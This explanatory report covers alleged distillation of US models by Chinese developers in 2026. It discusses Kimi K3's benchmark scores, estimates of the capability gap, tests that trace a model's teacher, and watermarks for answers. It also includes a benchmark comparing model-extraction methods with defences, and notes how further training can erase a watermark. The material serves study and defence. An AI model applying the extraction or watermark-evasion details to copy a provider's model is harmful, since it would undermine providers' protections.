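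Without such an agreement, a single request doesn't show whether the sender wants to mark the answer, train on it or just use it. Volume is more informative. Artificial Analysis' complete set of tests took K3 about 132 million output tokens in July. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax could have obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens from the exchanges Anthropic reported in February. That assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, and would be enough for

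150 billion / 132 million ≈ 1,100 complete runs of the index

at the low end, and about 3,000 at the high end. No plausible testing programme needs that many. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would amount to only 11 to 28 runs on the same assumption, and Lambert thought that so few would have a negligible effect on its next model.

The pattern of questions also helps distinguish evaluation from distillation. An evaluator asks each new model the same fixed set of questions, perhaps several times to reduce the effect of chance, and then stops. A distiller usually wants variety, so it keeps sending new questions in the same format and concentrates on skills its own model lacks. But the decisive difference is whether anyone trains on the answers. Traffic records rarely show this, and even an honest evaluator could train on the answers a year later.

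### Whether restrictions hinder evaluators

Measures against imitation can also affect evaluators, because imitators and evaluators both send large automated batches of difficult questions. The ban on automatic extraction in OpenAI's consumer terms seems to cover a researcher who runs a benchmark through the ChatGPT app. When a company hides a model's reasoning, evaluators lose a way to check whether the model solved a problem or remembered the answer.

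Even so, independent testing has continued. Artificial Analysis published its K3 results the day after the model launched and has scored each major closed model of the summer. Lambert recalls that American academics and open-model developers once worried a great deal about the bans on training competing models, but that the worry faded during 2024. He knows of no action against smaller developers. The burden probably falls most on researchers in countries where a model isn't sold and on small teams that can't ask a provider for special access.

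Safeguards against misuse can be a greater obstacle to comparing models. Claude Fable 5 refused most of the requests in GeneBench-Pro, a test of judgment in computational biology, according to Mowshowitz. K3 beat Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 on this test, but that result is little help in judging whether K3 knows more biology than Fable 5.

Testing a closed model can also expose the evaluator's private questions, because they go to the developer's servers, where the developer could save them. Evaluators can avoid this with an open-weights model by running it on their own machines.

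### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that China appeared to be "rapidly erasing America's lead". According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

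The table compares K3 with the two leading American models of the time. The scores for professional tasks are the same general kind of rating as Arena's. The ECI scores come from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which SCSP, an American policy institute, published in October.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, July version | 57 | 60 | 59 |
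| Arena, web-page code | 1,679 | 1,631 | 1,618 |
| GDPval-AA, professional tasks | 1,668 | 1,760 | Not given |
| AA-Briefcase, long office tasks | 1,543 | 1,574 | Below K3 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 158 | 163 | Not given |

K3 was clearly a strong model, but how close it looked to the leading models depended on the test. It led on web pages, came within three points of the top of the Intelligence Index and was far behind on the hardest mathematics. K3 looked stronger on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish, beating GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

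K3's size explains part of its improvement. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1 trillion for Moonshot's earlier K2 models, 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 753 billion for GLM-5.2. A larger model trained competently should be better, whether or not it learns from a rival. Mowshowitz doubted that K3 was much better in practice than expected for a Kimi model of that size.

A preliminary, unofficial ECI score also put K3 exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. If Moonshot had suddenly gained a great deal from Claude, K3 might have landed above the line. But this is weak evidence against distillation, since the earlier Chinese models that define the line may have benefited from it too, in which case a similar benefit to K3 would keep it on the line.

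### Benchmarks and ordinary use

Several observers thought K3 did better on tests than in use. Moonshot acknowledged "a noticeable gap in user experience" with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. The article also reported accusations of "benchmaxxing", or training a model to score well on standard tests in ways that make it less useful in general. Artificial Analysis found that K3 answered 46% of factual questions correctly, up from 33% for its predecessor, K2.6, but its hallucination rate rose from 39% to 51%.

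Private tests are the best check, because a developer can't train on questions it has never seen. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported that K3 came second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a fully private set of tasks with thousands of input files. K3 was slow, taking nearly an hour per task, and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8. Tuning to public tests can't explain K3's high rank unless the private tasks closely resemble public ones.

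Other Chinese models have done less well on private tests. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly level with GPT-5, about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek had presented it as comparable to the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautions that CAISI probably has a political agenda. But Epoch AI also notes that open-weights models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder on the public ones.

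The White House argued in its April memorandum that distilled models lack the full performance of the originals but can seem comparable "on select benchmarks". Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, citing GLM 5.1's cybersecurity ability as a counterexample.

### The gap since 2023

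Epoch AI measures the gap in months by taking the best Chinese model on a given day and finding the last date when the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. In early November 2025, for example, the best Chinese models scored about 145. OpenAI's o3, at about 147, had passed that level on 16 April, so the gap was nearly seven months. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the daily gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was widest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4.

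SCSP's estimates, read from Epoch AI's chart, show the gap shrinking from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then growing to about 9 by November 2025.

Epoch AI found that open models were four months behind closed ones on average from January to May 2026. Comparing open and closed models is nearly the same as comparing Chinese and American ones, because most leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if its score was statistically indistinguishable from the closed model's; requiring a higher score makes the gap six months. The table adds other estimates, including the British AI Security Institute's range for cyber tasks, reported by Mowshowitz, and Epoch AI's later estimate for cybersecurity, from Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

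| Comparison | Period | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and US models, ECI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Open and closed models, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, CAISI tests | Spring 2026 | 8 months |
| Open and closed models, British cyber tests | Before K3 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Open and closed models, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

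These estimates differ even on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. CAISI reported a widening gap, the Intelligence Index showed a fairly steady one, and the British tests showed a narrowing one. Stanford's annual AI Index also found a shrinking gap in Arena scores, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in April. Release dates make the trend harder to judge, because Chinese developers appear to fall further behind each day until one releases a new model and suddenly narrows the gap.

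The gap for a single model can vary just as much. K3's preliminary score implied that it was about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. On SCSP's later figures it was five points behind Fable 5. The American frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, so five points is about

5 / 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3 months

GPT-5.5 had also scored 158 in Epoch AI's May figures, and OpenAI had released it only 12 weeks before K3. This last comparison is rough because Epoch AI recalculates all its scores as it adds results.

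The gap between American and Chinese models is wider in the newest figures. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 166 on the ECI, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The top American score had risen 11 points in the five months since Fable 5, whereas the earlier trend would have added about 6. On the Intelligence Index, Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that the gap might grow to nine months.

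K3.1 Pro's score of 47 can't be compared directly with K3's 57 in July because the index changed in between. If the November scores use version 4.3, K3.1 Pro scored three points higher than K3 and matched GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic improved its model much more than Moonshot did.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian observes that evaluations over the past year consistently showed Chinese models behind, while people kept describing China as catching up. Both can be true, because a developer can remain behind while the gap shrinks. But many of the strongest claims about China's progress rest on results from one benchmark in the week of a model's release.

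### Why a gap might narrow

Distillation, or training on the answers of another company's model, is only one of several ways for a developer with less computing power to keep up. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. A smaller company can also compensate by finding better methods or adopting those of other companies.

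Moonshot has done original research. It built K3 with two new components: Kimi Delta Attention, which changes how information moves through a long text, and Attention Residuals, which changes how it moves between the model's layers. In Moonshot's experiments, a model with a version of Attention Residuals needed 20% less training computation to match a standard model. Moonshot says that these and other changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computation into performance. It published the designs, so others can test them.

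Developers also learn from one another's ideas without copying answers from one another's models. After OpenAI showed with o1 that training a model to reason at length worked, several companies produced reasoning models within months. Epoch AI doubts that borrowing ideas could make up for a tenfold difference in computing power, because the larger companies can borrow too and a company that knows exactly what to do still needs months to train a model.

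Distillation arguably helps the follower more than the leader. The company with the best model has no stronger one to learn from, although it can use its own unreleased models as teachers. Answers from Claude can also substitute for computing power that a Chinese company can't easily buy. Lambert points out that a laboratory short of chips may find accessing a banned API far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors.

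Nathan Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important. In *How distillation is used today*, he explains that its main use is near the start of the later stages of training, where perhaps a million good examples teach a model how to reason or give it a start in an unfamiliar field. The developer must then generate and filter more data and do a lot of reinforcement learning, which now accounts for a larger share of the final performance. Most of the computing power in reinforcement learning goes into the model's own attempts, which a rival's answers can't replace.

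In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) agrees that a rival's answers help a model start reasoning, but calls the overall effect "oversold". He also doubts that cutting off access would greatly slow Chinese developers. Lambert and Beren know how training works, but neither can see Moonshot's records. Lambert also builds open models using other models' outputs, so he has some stake in the technique's reputation.

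Most observers who have looked closely at K3 attribute its performance to more than one cause. Mowshowitz called it "somewhat distilled" and thought Claude's answers clearly explained part of its performance, but nowhere near all of it. He cited researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that K3's pretraining was about eight months behind the American frontier and its later training was closer, and he attributed some of that closeness to distillation. Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI, did not think distillation could explain away K3's performance. His view carries some weight because his employer had reason to prefer the opposite conclusion.

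### The disagreement over distillation's share

In November 2026, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* reported conflicting explanations of how Chinese models had narrowed the gap with US models. A US official familiar with talks held in Chengdu in July said Washington believed industrial-scale distillation was the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

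All three spoke anonymously, and Reuters quotes no figures from any of them. The official's government was trying to restrict both distillation and chip sales, and people close to Chinese developers would naturally prefer to credit Chinese engineers. The claims also differ less than they appear to, because distillation could be the largest single factor and still account for less than half of the improvement.

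Reuters' documentary evidence is stronger, but it concerns how widely distillation is used. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that distillation from US models had become common industrial practice. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The same researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work. Such papers show that distillation is widespread and often done openly, but most describe small models for particular tasks, so they don't show how much distillation contributed to a model like K3.

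Epoch AI came nearest to a quantitative estimate in April, when it suggested that distillation might reduce the computing power a company needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. It called the evidence patchy. The result also depends heavily on the test. In DeepSeek's experiments with R1's answers, the apparent reduction was several-fold on graduate-level science but more than a hundredfold on competition mathematics. Olmo 3 outperformed comparable open models with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in that case.

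Suppose an American company has ten times the computing power of a Chinese one, and distillation cuts the Chinese company's needs to a third. The effective disadvantage falls from 10 to about 3.3. Because these factors multiply, it makes sense to measure the share of the gap closed with logarithms:

log 3 / log 10 ≈ 48%

With a fivefold saving, it would be 70%. Epoch AI's rough range is therefore compatible with both the US official's view and the opposing one. The range also concerns computing power in general, not the measured gap between any two models.

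SCSP, which favours stronger action against distillation, concedes that benchmark data alone can't separate China's own progress from gains due to distillation. The autumn figures can't either. The gap widened after American companies strengthened their defences, as it should have if distillation had been the main cause of the earlier narrowing. But Chinese companies were also losing access to rented American chips during these months, and Anthropic and OpenAI released models that were better than the earlier trend predicted, which would have widened the gap even without any distillation.

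## Tests that try to trace a model's origin

Test scores can't show whether a model improved through distillation or through its developer's own work, so researchers have looked for more direct evidence in finished models. A student model might keep traces of its teacher in its wording, its mistakes or the probabilities it assigns to particular words.

Two models can resemble each other for several reasons. Their developers may have started from the same open model, as many have done with Alibaba's Qwen. They may have trained on the same web pages or the same public collection of answers. Or one developer may have distilled the other's model. A test that can't distinguish these causes may detect a real connection and still lead to a false accusation of distillation.

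### Names and shared phrases

People often suspect distillation when a model gives the wrong name. After DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, for example, users posted replies in which it called itself ChatGPT. This is weak evidence because a language model has no separate record of who made it. It answers questions about its identity by predicting likely text, and many web pages now show an assistant introducing itself as ChatGPT. DeepSeek has acknowledged that its pretraining data included answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 could have learned the name without anyone at DeepSeek querying ChatGPT.

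A model's correct statement of its own name is also weak evidence that it wasn't trained on a rival's outputs. A developer can delete the rival's name from the training data, and software often supplies the correct one. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) shows that the standard chat format for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Instruct models inserts a statement that the model is Qwen and that Alibaba Cloud created it, unless someone provides other instructions.

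Shared phrases have the same weakness, because a habit common to many models can't identify one of them. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) mentions that AI models in general seem to often use the word "quietly" and sentences that reject one description in favour of another.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, tested how reliably a model's wording reveals its teacher. They trained 24 students, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, on answers from three open models and kept the 19 that improved. They then compared each student's writing with that of four possible teachers, so a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. Counting shared word sequences identified the right teacher for all seven students of Llama 3.3 70B, but for only two of six students of Qwen3-8B and none of six students of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

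### Tests for a shared base model

Stemma compares models by their mistakes. Many models give the right answer to a question, but two unrelated models are less likely to give the same unusual wrong answer. Scholars trace the ancestry of manuscripts in a similar way, using variants that one copyist passed on to the next.

Zhang and colleagues give the source model 3,000 multiple-choice questions, rotating the order of the options. They look for questions on which the model keeps choosing the same wrong option, clearly prefers it to the others, and differs from an unrelated model. The best 40 questions become its fingerprint. They then ask the suspect model these questions, in four rotations each, and count how many of the 160 answers match.

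In one example, the source was Qwen-2.5-7B. Its instruction-tuned version made the same choice as the source on 39 of the 40 questions. Qwen3-1.7B, which has a different origin, matched the source on 10, the number expected from guessing among four options.

Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. It detected 87.8% of the related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 19.4% for the best of four older methods. Changing the suspect model's instructions or settings had little effect on detection. The model's provider could defeat the test more easily by recognising the public questions and changing the answers.

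"Related" here means descended from the same base model. One of the 56 models is a Mistral model that someone trained on answers from DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter Qwen student. Zhang and colleagues count it as related to Mistral and unrelated to any Qwen model, so a test scores well by rating it as unrelated to the Qwen model that taught it.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, compare a suspect with a whole list of candidates at once. They give every model up to 100,000 unfinished sentences and measure how far each candidate's continuations are from the suspect's. For the closest candidate, they calculate

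t = (its average distance − the average for all candidates) / standard error

The researchers then shuffle the distances among the candidates 1,000 times to see how low t would fall by chance. If the real t is lower than in at least 95% of the shuffles, they name that candidate as a source, remove it and repeat the test on the rest. The procedure can therefore identify several sources, or none.

The main collection contained 455 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. When a list of 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the procedure found both in 96% of tests. It selected 2.1 models on average, so it seldom included one that was not an ancestor. Errors became more common on long lists when there was at most one true ancestor, partly because a longer list was more likely to include another model from the same family.

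Qiu and colleagues define a source as a model that someone fine-tuned, compressed or otherwise modified to make the suspect model. Like Stemma, their test could help show that an American company had built a product on a Chinese open model, but it isn't designed to show that Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

To look for a teacher, Rawat and colleagues measure what changed between two versions of a model. They collect answers from each possible teacher and calculate the average penalty per token that each version gives them, which is low when the version finds the text predictable. The score for a teacher is

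score = penalty from the earlier version − penalty from the later version

Suppose the earlier version has a penalty of 0.90 on candidate teacher A's answers and 0.60 on candidate teacher B's, and the later version has penalties of 0.70 and 0.55. B's answers are still more predictable to the later version, perhaps because B's writing is simple. But the penalty fell by 0.20 for A and only 0.05 for B, which suggests that A was the teacher.

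This method identified the right teacher for all 19 students, while the later version's penalty alone did so for only two. It also worked almost perfectly on public models with known teachers, including the six students that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. Rawat and colleagues conclude that one of the candidates was the teacher only if the best candidate wins by a set margin on two separate collections of questions.

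The test needs token probabilities from the suspect and its predecessor, but only text from the possible teachers. Outsiders could therefore use it to check whether an open Chinese model learned from a closed American one. They would still need a predecessor that had not learned from the same teacher. Moonshot's K2 models are the obvious choice for testing K3, but US agencies allege that Moonshot was already collecting Claude's answers in mid-2025. If so, K2 might also predict Claude's answers well, and the comparison would miss part of what Moonshot had copied.

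Rawat and colleagues also assume that a model learned from a single teacher and that supervised fine-tuning was the last stage of its training. But the US agencies accuse Moonshot of using models from several companies, and frontier developers usually follow fine-tuning with a lot of reinforcement learning.

When Rawat and colleagues applied the method to Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the best match was DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek's licence allows anyone to distil R1, so distilling it into QwQ-32B would not be a breach. The match could also be indirect, because possible teachers may have learned from one another or from a third model. One of the researchers works for OpenAI, which has an interest in such tests, but the team has published its code.

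Researchers found a more specific trace in the output of OpenAI's o1 and o3, which use unusual typographic characters much more often than other models. Models trained on their answers also come to use these characters more often. Ordinary cleaning of the training text might remove the characters, so their absence would be weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on o1 or o3 output.

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, train their own comparison models instead of relying on a predecessor. They train some on the teacher's reasoning traces and others only on reference answers, then compare the suspect's score with both groups. With Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B models as the suspects, the test detected every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02. But the second group saw no model's reasoning at all, so a suspect that had learned from a different reasoning model would be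 a harder case.

### Planting a signal in the answers

A provider can also mark its answers in advance. In a common scheme, before the model writes each token, software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to split the vocabulary into two halves, one of them called green. The software then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. The text looks ordinary to readers, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens.

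Text written without the key should be about half green. Suppose that 560 of a suspect's 1,000 tokens are green:

expected number = 1,000 × 0.5 = 500

standard deviation = √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 15.8

z = (560 − 500) / 15.8 ≈ 3.8

An excess this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) uses a more conservative formula, which gives a probability of e^(−2 × 1,000 × 0.06²), or about 1 in 1,300.

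Both calculations assume that the 1,000 choices are independent. If a model repeats a phrase 60 times, the same context produces the same green list each time, so a single coincidence could look like a strong signal. Testers therefore count each context only once.

In 2020, computer-vision researchers showed that marked images leave a detectable trace in a model trained on them, and called such data radioactive. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tom Sander and colleagues found the same effect in language models in 2024. A student model trained on marked answers uses the tokens that the mark favours slightly too often, even when answering new questions.

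Xu and colleagues strengthened the effect by adapting an earlier method, which several of them had helped to design, for spoiling a student's training. A small stand-in for the unknown student gives each possible token a probability q. The provider then adjusts the token's score in proportion to

q × (g − G)

where g is 1 for a green token and 0 for any other, and G is the total probability of the green tokens. Suppose the stand-in gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first and last are green. G is 0.7, so the adjustments are +0.18, −0.21 and +0.03. The ordinary scheme would raise both green tokens equally, whereas this one concentrates on the green token that a student is more likely to adopt.

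Chang and colleagues at Meta instead look for the signal in parameter changes. They ask the suspect about 1,900 questions and calculate how training on its answers would change a small, fixed model's parameters. They do the same for the teacher's answers under the real key and under 999 decoy keys that the teacher never used in public. After removing the changes that answers from ordinary models also produce, they rank the keys by how closely the remaining changes match the suspect's. If the real key ranks first out of 1,000, the p-value is 0.001.

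The table compares the methods. The window is the number of preceding tokens that the watermark depends on.

| Test | Training examples per student | Students detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues: ordinary green lists | About 7,500 | 24% | 0 of 100 models |
| Xu and colleagues: adjusted green lists | About 7,500 | 55% | 0 of 100 models |
| Sander's 2024 detector, one-token window | 1,900 | 29% | 0.1% |
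| Sander's 2024 detector, three-token window | 1,900 | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Chang and colleagues: one-token window | 1,900 | 79% | 0.1% |
| Chang and colleagues: three-token window | 1,900 | 45% | 0.1% |

Xu and colleagues' results come from school mathematics problems, with a 7-billion-parameter teacher distilled from R1 and a 3-billion-parameter Llama student. The test produced no false positives among 100 models, which is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The marking also reduced the teacher's accuracy, which was 67% at this strength and about 80% at a weaker setting. A company could protect other customers by marking only its answers to suspicious requests, but the signal weakens as the marked share of the student's training data falls.

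Chang and colleagues' watermark does not have this drawback, because it changes only the source of the random numbers used to choose between likely tokens. For each window, they trained 1,200 students with between 135 million and 8.2 billion parameters on mathematics answers from DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter Qwen student. Most of the students they failed to detect had not learned the mathematics.

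Dilution weakened their test too. With a three-token window and a false-positive rate of 1%, it performed no better than chance when 10% or less of the training data carried the mark, but detected more than 90% of students when at least 75% of the data did. The questions also had to match the subject the student had learned. With a one-token window, the test detected every student on mathematics questions like those in training, but only 5% on programming questions.

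Further training had mixed effects. Reinforcement learning, which developers often use after imitation, hardly weakened the signal. But when Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the students on unmarked reasoning text, the detection rate at the same false-positive level fell to 1%, the rate expected by chance. A frontier developer might well do such training for ordinary reasons, without knowing about any watermark.

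Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, hide the signal in the structure of a model's concluding sentences instead of its choice of words. They train the teacher to use particular structures when it answers questions on one subject, such as medicine, and then ask a suspect 100 questions on that subject. They estimate that an unmarked model would match a structure by accident at most 2.95% of the time. For a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold is

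100 × 0.0295 + √(50 × ln 1,000) ≈ 21.5

which they round up to 22 matches. One student passed the threshold even though only 5% of its training data came from the marked subject. This suggests that a distinctive habit can survive more dilution than a faint bias in word choice, but the experiments used small Qwen and Llama models.

### Claude's watermark

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text, to comply with the EU's AI Act. The watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and which also changes only the source of randomness. When Chang and colleagues used SynthID as the teacher's watermark, their test detected all 50 students with a one-token window and 96% with a three-token window, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

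The watermark arrived too late for the main disputes. Anthropic's largest counts of Alibaba's and Moonshot's traffic cover May to July 2026, and Moonshot released K3 in July. Answers collected in those months would not carry the mark. Anthropic is now adding it to older models too, but says some of them may not carry it reliably if the customer changes the sampling settings.

Watermarking is also weaker in code, because a watermark can affect the choice of token only where several would do equally well. Anthropic says the watermark is sparser in code and factual text, where often only one token is right. Coding was among the main abilities that Anthropic accused MiniMax and Moonshot of targeting, so the watermark may be weakest in the answers most relevant to those accusations.

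Anthropic designed the watermark to show whether Claude probably helped write a piece of text. The watermark is much harder to find in a student model's output, because the student reproduces only a faint version of it. Anthropic plans to let the public check text for the watermark, but a check built for Claude's writing may miss the fainter version in a student's output.

### How a test can accuse the wrong company

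A false-positive rate that sounds low can still produce mostly false accusations when real cases are rare among the models tested. Suppose a company tests 1,000 models, 20 of which learned from its marked answers, and that Chang and colleagues' rates for the three-token window apply. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the test detects 80% of the real cases, so it correctly flags 16 models and wrongly flags about 49. At 0.1%, it detects 45%, so it correctly flags nine and wrongly flags about one. Of the two thresholds, only the stricter one could support an accusation, though it misses more than half of the real cases.

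The rate of false alarms also varies by key. With the threshold set at 5%, the median key flagged 4.3% of the unmarked models that Chang and colleagues checked, but the worst key flagged 23 to 26%, depending on the window. Chance alone could raise the rate for the worst of 1,000 keys to only about 13.5% in a sample of that size. A company should therefore test its own key on many unmarked models before it accuses anyone.

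A watermark in a student's output, even when correctly detected, shows only that the student trained on marked text. The developer may have downloaded that text from a public collection. Chang and colleagues' test fails when little of the data is marked, so a few marked web pages would probably not trigger it, but a large public data set of Claude's answers might.

A negative result can mislead as well. Qiu and colleagues suggest using their p-value as a "non-infringement score". It averaged more than 0.85 when the candidate list contained no true ancestor. But a high p-value means only that no candidate stood out. The true source may be missing from the list, or its influence may be too weak for the test to detect.

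Zhang and colleagues warn that a false match could cause legal or reputational harm, and that nobody should attribute a model using Stemma alone. The same caution applies to tests for a teacher model, where the accusation is usually more serious.

### What a public dispute would require

The planted-signal studies used students with at most 8.2 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Most of the students also learned from one teacher in a single round of fine-tuning. A convincing test would need to work on a frontier-size model that had learned from several teachers and then gone through months of other training. Only a few companies could afford to train such a model as an experiment.

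Tests without a planted signal also need control models that are known not to have learned from the alleged teacher. These are hard to find now that so much AI-generated text is on the web. Rawat and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by choosing most of their teachers and students from different American companies, reasoning that legal constraints limit distillation between them. Elon Musk's testimony that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models shows that this assumption isn't always safe, although Rawat and colleagues didn't include Grok in their controlled experiments. Watermarks have an advantage here because testers can compare results for the real key with results for decoy keys, whatever else the suspect model has trained on.

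Their disadvantage is that only someone with the key can run the test, and publishing the key would make the watermark easier to forge or remove. Chang and colleagues allow for an authorised third party to run the audit, whose result would be more credible than the accuser's. That party would need the key, access to the teacher, and about 450 hours of computing on a single graphics processor to prepare the comparison answers. Testing each suspect would then take only 1.6 more hours.

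Tracing may be most likely to succeed when the accused model has open weights and the provider of its alleged teacher has kept the answers it sold. Chang and colleagues tried an older detector that directly examines a student's predictions on the answers it trained on. With a three-token window and a false-positive rate of 1%, it still detected 95% of the students whose signal had almost vanished from their writing after further training. A provider could attempt the same test if its records showed which answers the accused company had bought and those answers were watermarked when sold.

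## Experiments on defences

Planted signals can help identify a student model only after someone has trained it. Other defences try to prevent the copying or make it less rewarding. Providers of commercial models decide who may open an account, monitor traffic, choose how much reasoning to show and sometimes alter replies. They can also warn one another about suspicious customers. Researchers have tested the technical defences far more than the identity checks or the warnings.

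### A common test of attacks and defences

Most papers on defences use their own models, questions and method of copying, which makes their results hard to compare. In October 2026 Liu, Zhao and colleagues published a benchmark that tests six extraction methods and ten defences under matched conditions. They compared the extraction methods by training Llama 3.1 8B on answers from Llama 3.3 70B, and the defences by training Qwen2.5-7B on answers from Qwen2.5-72B. The two models being copied date from 2024 and are much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

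The table shows the results with 1,000 questions. The average score covers six tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. Similarity measures how close the student's answers are to the teacher's on 3,000 other prompts, where 1 means identical and unrelated sentences would score roughly 0. Repetition is the share of four-word sequences in an answer that repeat earlier ones.

| Method | What the student learns from | Average score | Similarity | Repetition |
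|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | The teacher's replies | 61.10% | 0.337 | 12.4% |
| SODA | Pairs of teacher and student replies | 61.12% | 0.338 | 12.2% |
| Model Leeching | Answers extracted from replies to templated questions | 61.05% | 0.073 | 5.5% |
| QEDKS | Replies to templated and follow-up questions | 59.10% | 0.349 | 11.9% |
| LoRD | The teacher's replies and the student's own attempts | 57.41% | 0.289 | 18.8% |
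| GAD | Scores from a discriminator | 55.80% | 0.148 | 56.3% |

Plain fine-tuning (SeqKD) did about as well as any of the more elaborate methods. GAD, the discriminator method that Ye and colleagues had used successfully with about 200,000 prompts, did worst, possibly because 1,000 questions are too few for it. Model Leeching matched the best methods on the tests, but the model it trained sounded much less like the teacher.

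The researchers also varied the number of questions for four of the methods.

| Method | 100 questions | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70% | 61.10% | 60.54% |
| SODA | 60.86% | 61.12% | 61.44% |
| Model Leeching | 61.68% | 61.05% | 56.30% |
| QEDKS | 59.88% | 59.10% | 57.69% |

Giving SeqKD a hundred times as many questions barely improved its test score, while its similarity to the teacher fell from 0.343 to 0.139 and its repetition rose from 12% to 46%. The score probably changed little because Meta had already trained the Llama student to answer similar questions, so it had little left to learn. The results tables omit the student's score before training, so readers can't tell how much any method taught it. This also limits the tests of defences. If the student learns little without a defence, the tests can't show much about how well a defence prevents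 learning.

### Identity checks and regional limits

A provider can refuse customers from certain countries and ask the others to prove who they are. Identity checks also strengthen legal deterrents, since a company can enforce its terms only against someone it can find.

In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend stricter checks but also describe how poorly regional limits have worked. They say the accused companies reached American models through resellers, cloud platforms and services that combine several providers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, yet it attributed more than 151 million exchanges over three months to Alibaba.

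No experiment seems to have measured how much copying identity checks prevent. Their main effect may be to raise the price. Anthropic traced its first 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 accounts. Suppose stricter checks added $50 to the cost of getting each account, a figure chosen for illustration:

24,000 × $50 = $1.2 million

That is two and a half times the $480,000 estimated earlier for the answers themselves. It would matter to a small laboratory, but probably not to a company the size of Alibaba.

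Checks can continue after a customer signs up. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies suggest looking for accounts that run around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost at once, sudden changes in identifying details, and groups of accounts that act together. Honest customers do some of these things too. A firm that processes insurance claims automatically may use its account around the clock, and a programmer with a deadline may reach a new subscription's usage limit on the first day.

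Identity checks also reduce ordinary users' privacy and inconvenience them. People without suitable documents, or in countries the provider doesn't serve, may lose access entirely.

### Detecting suspicious traffic

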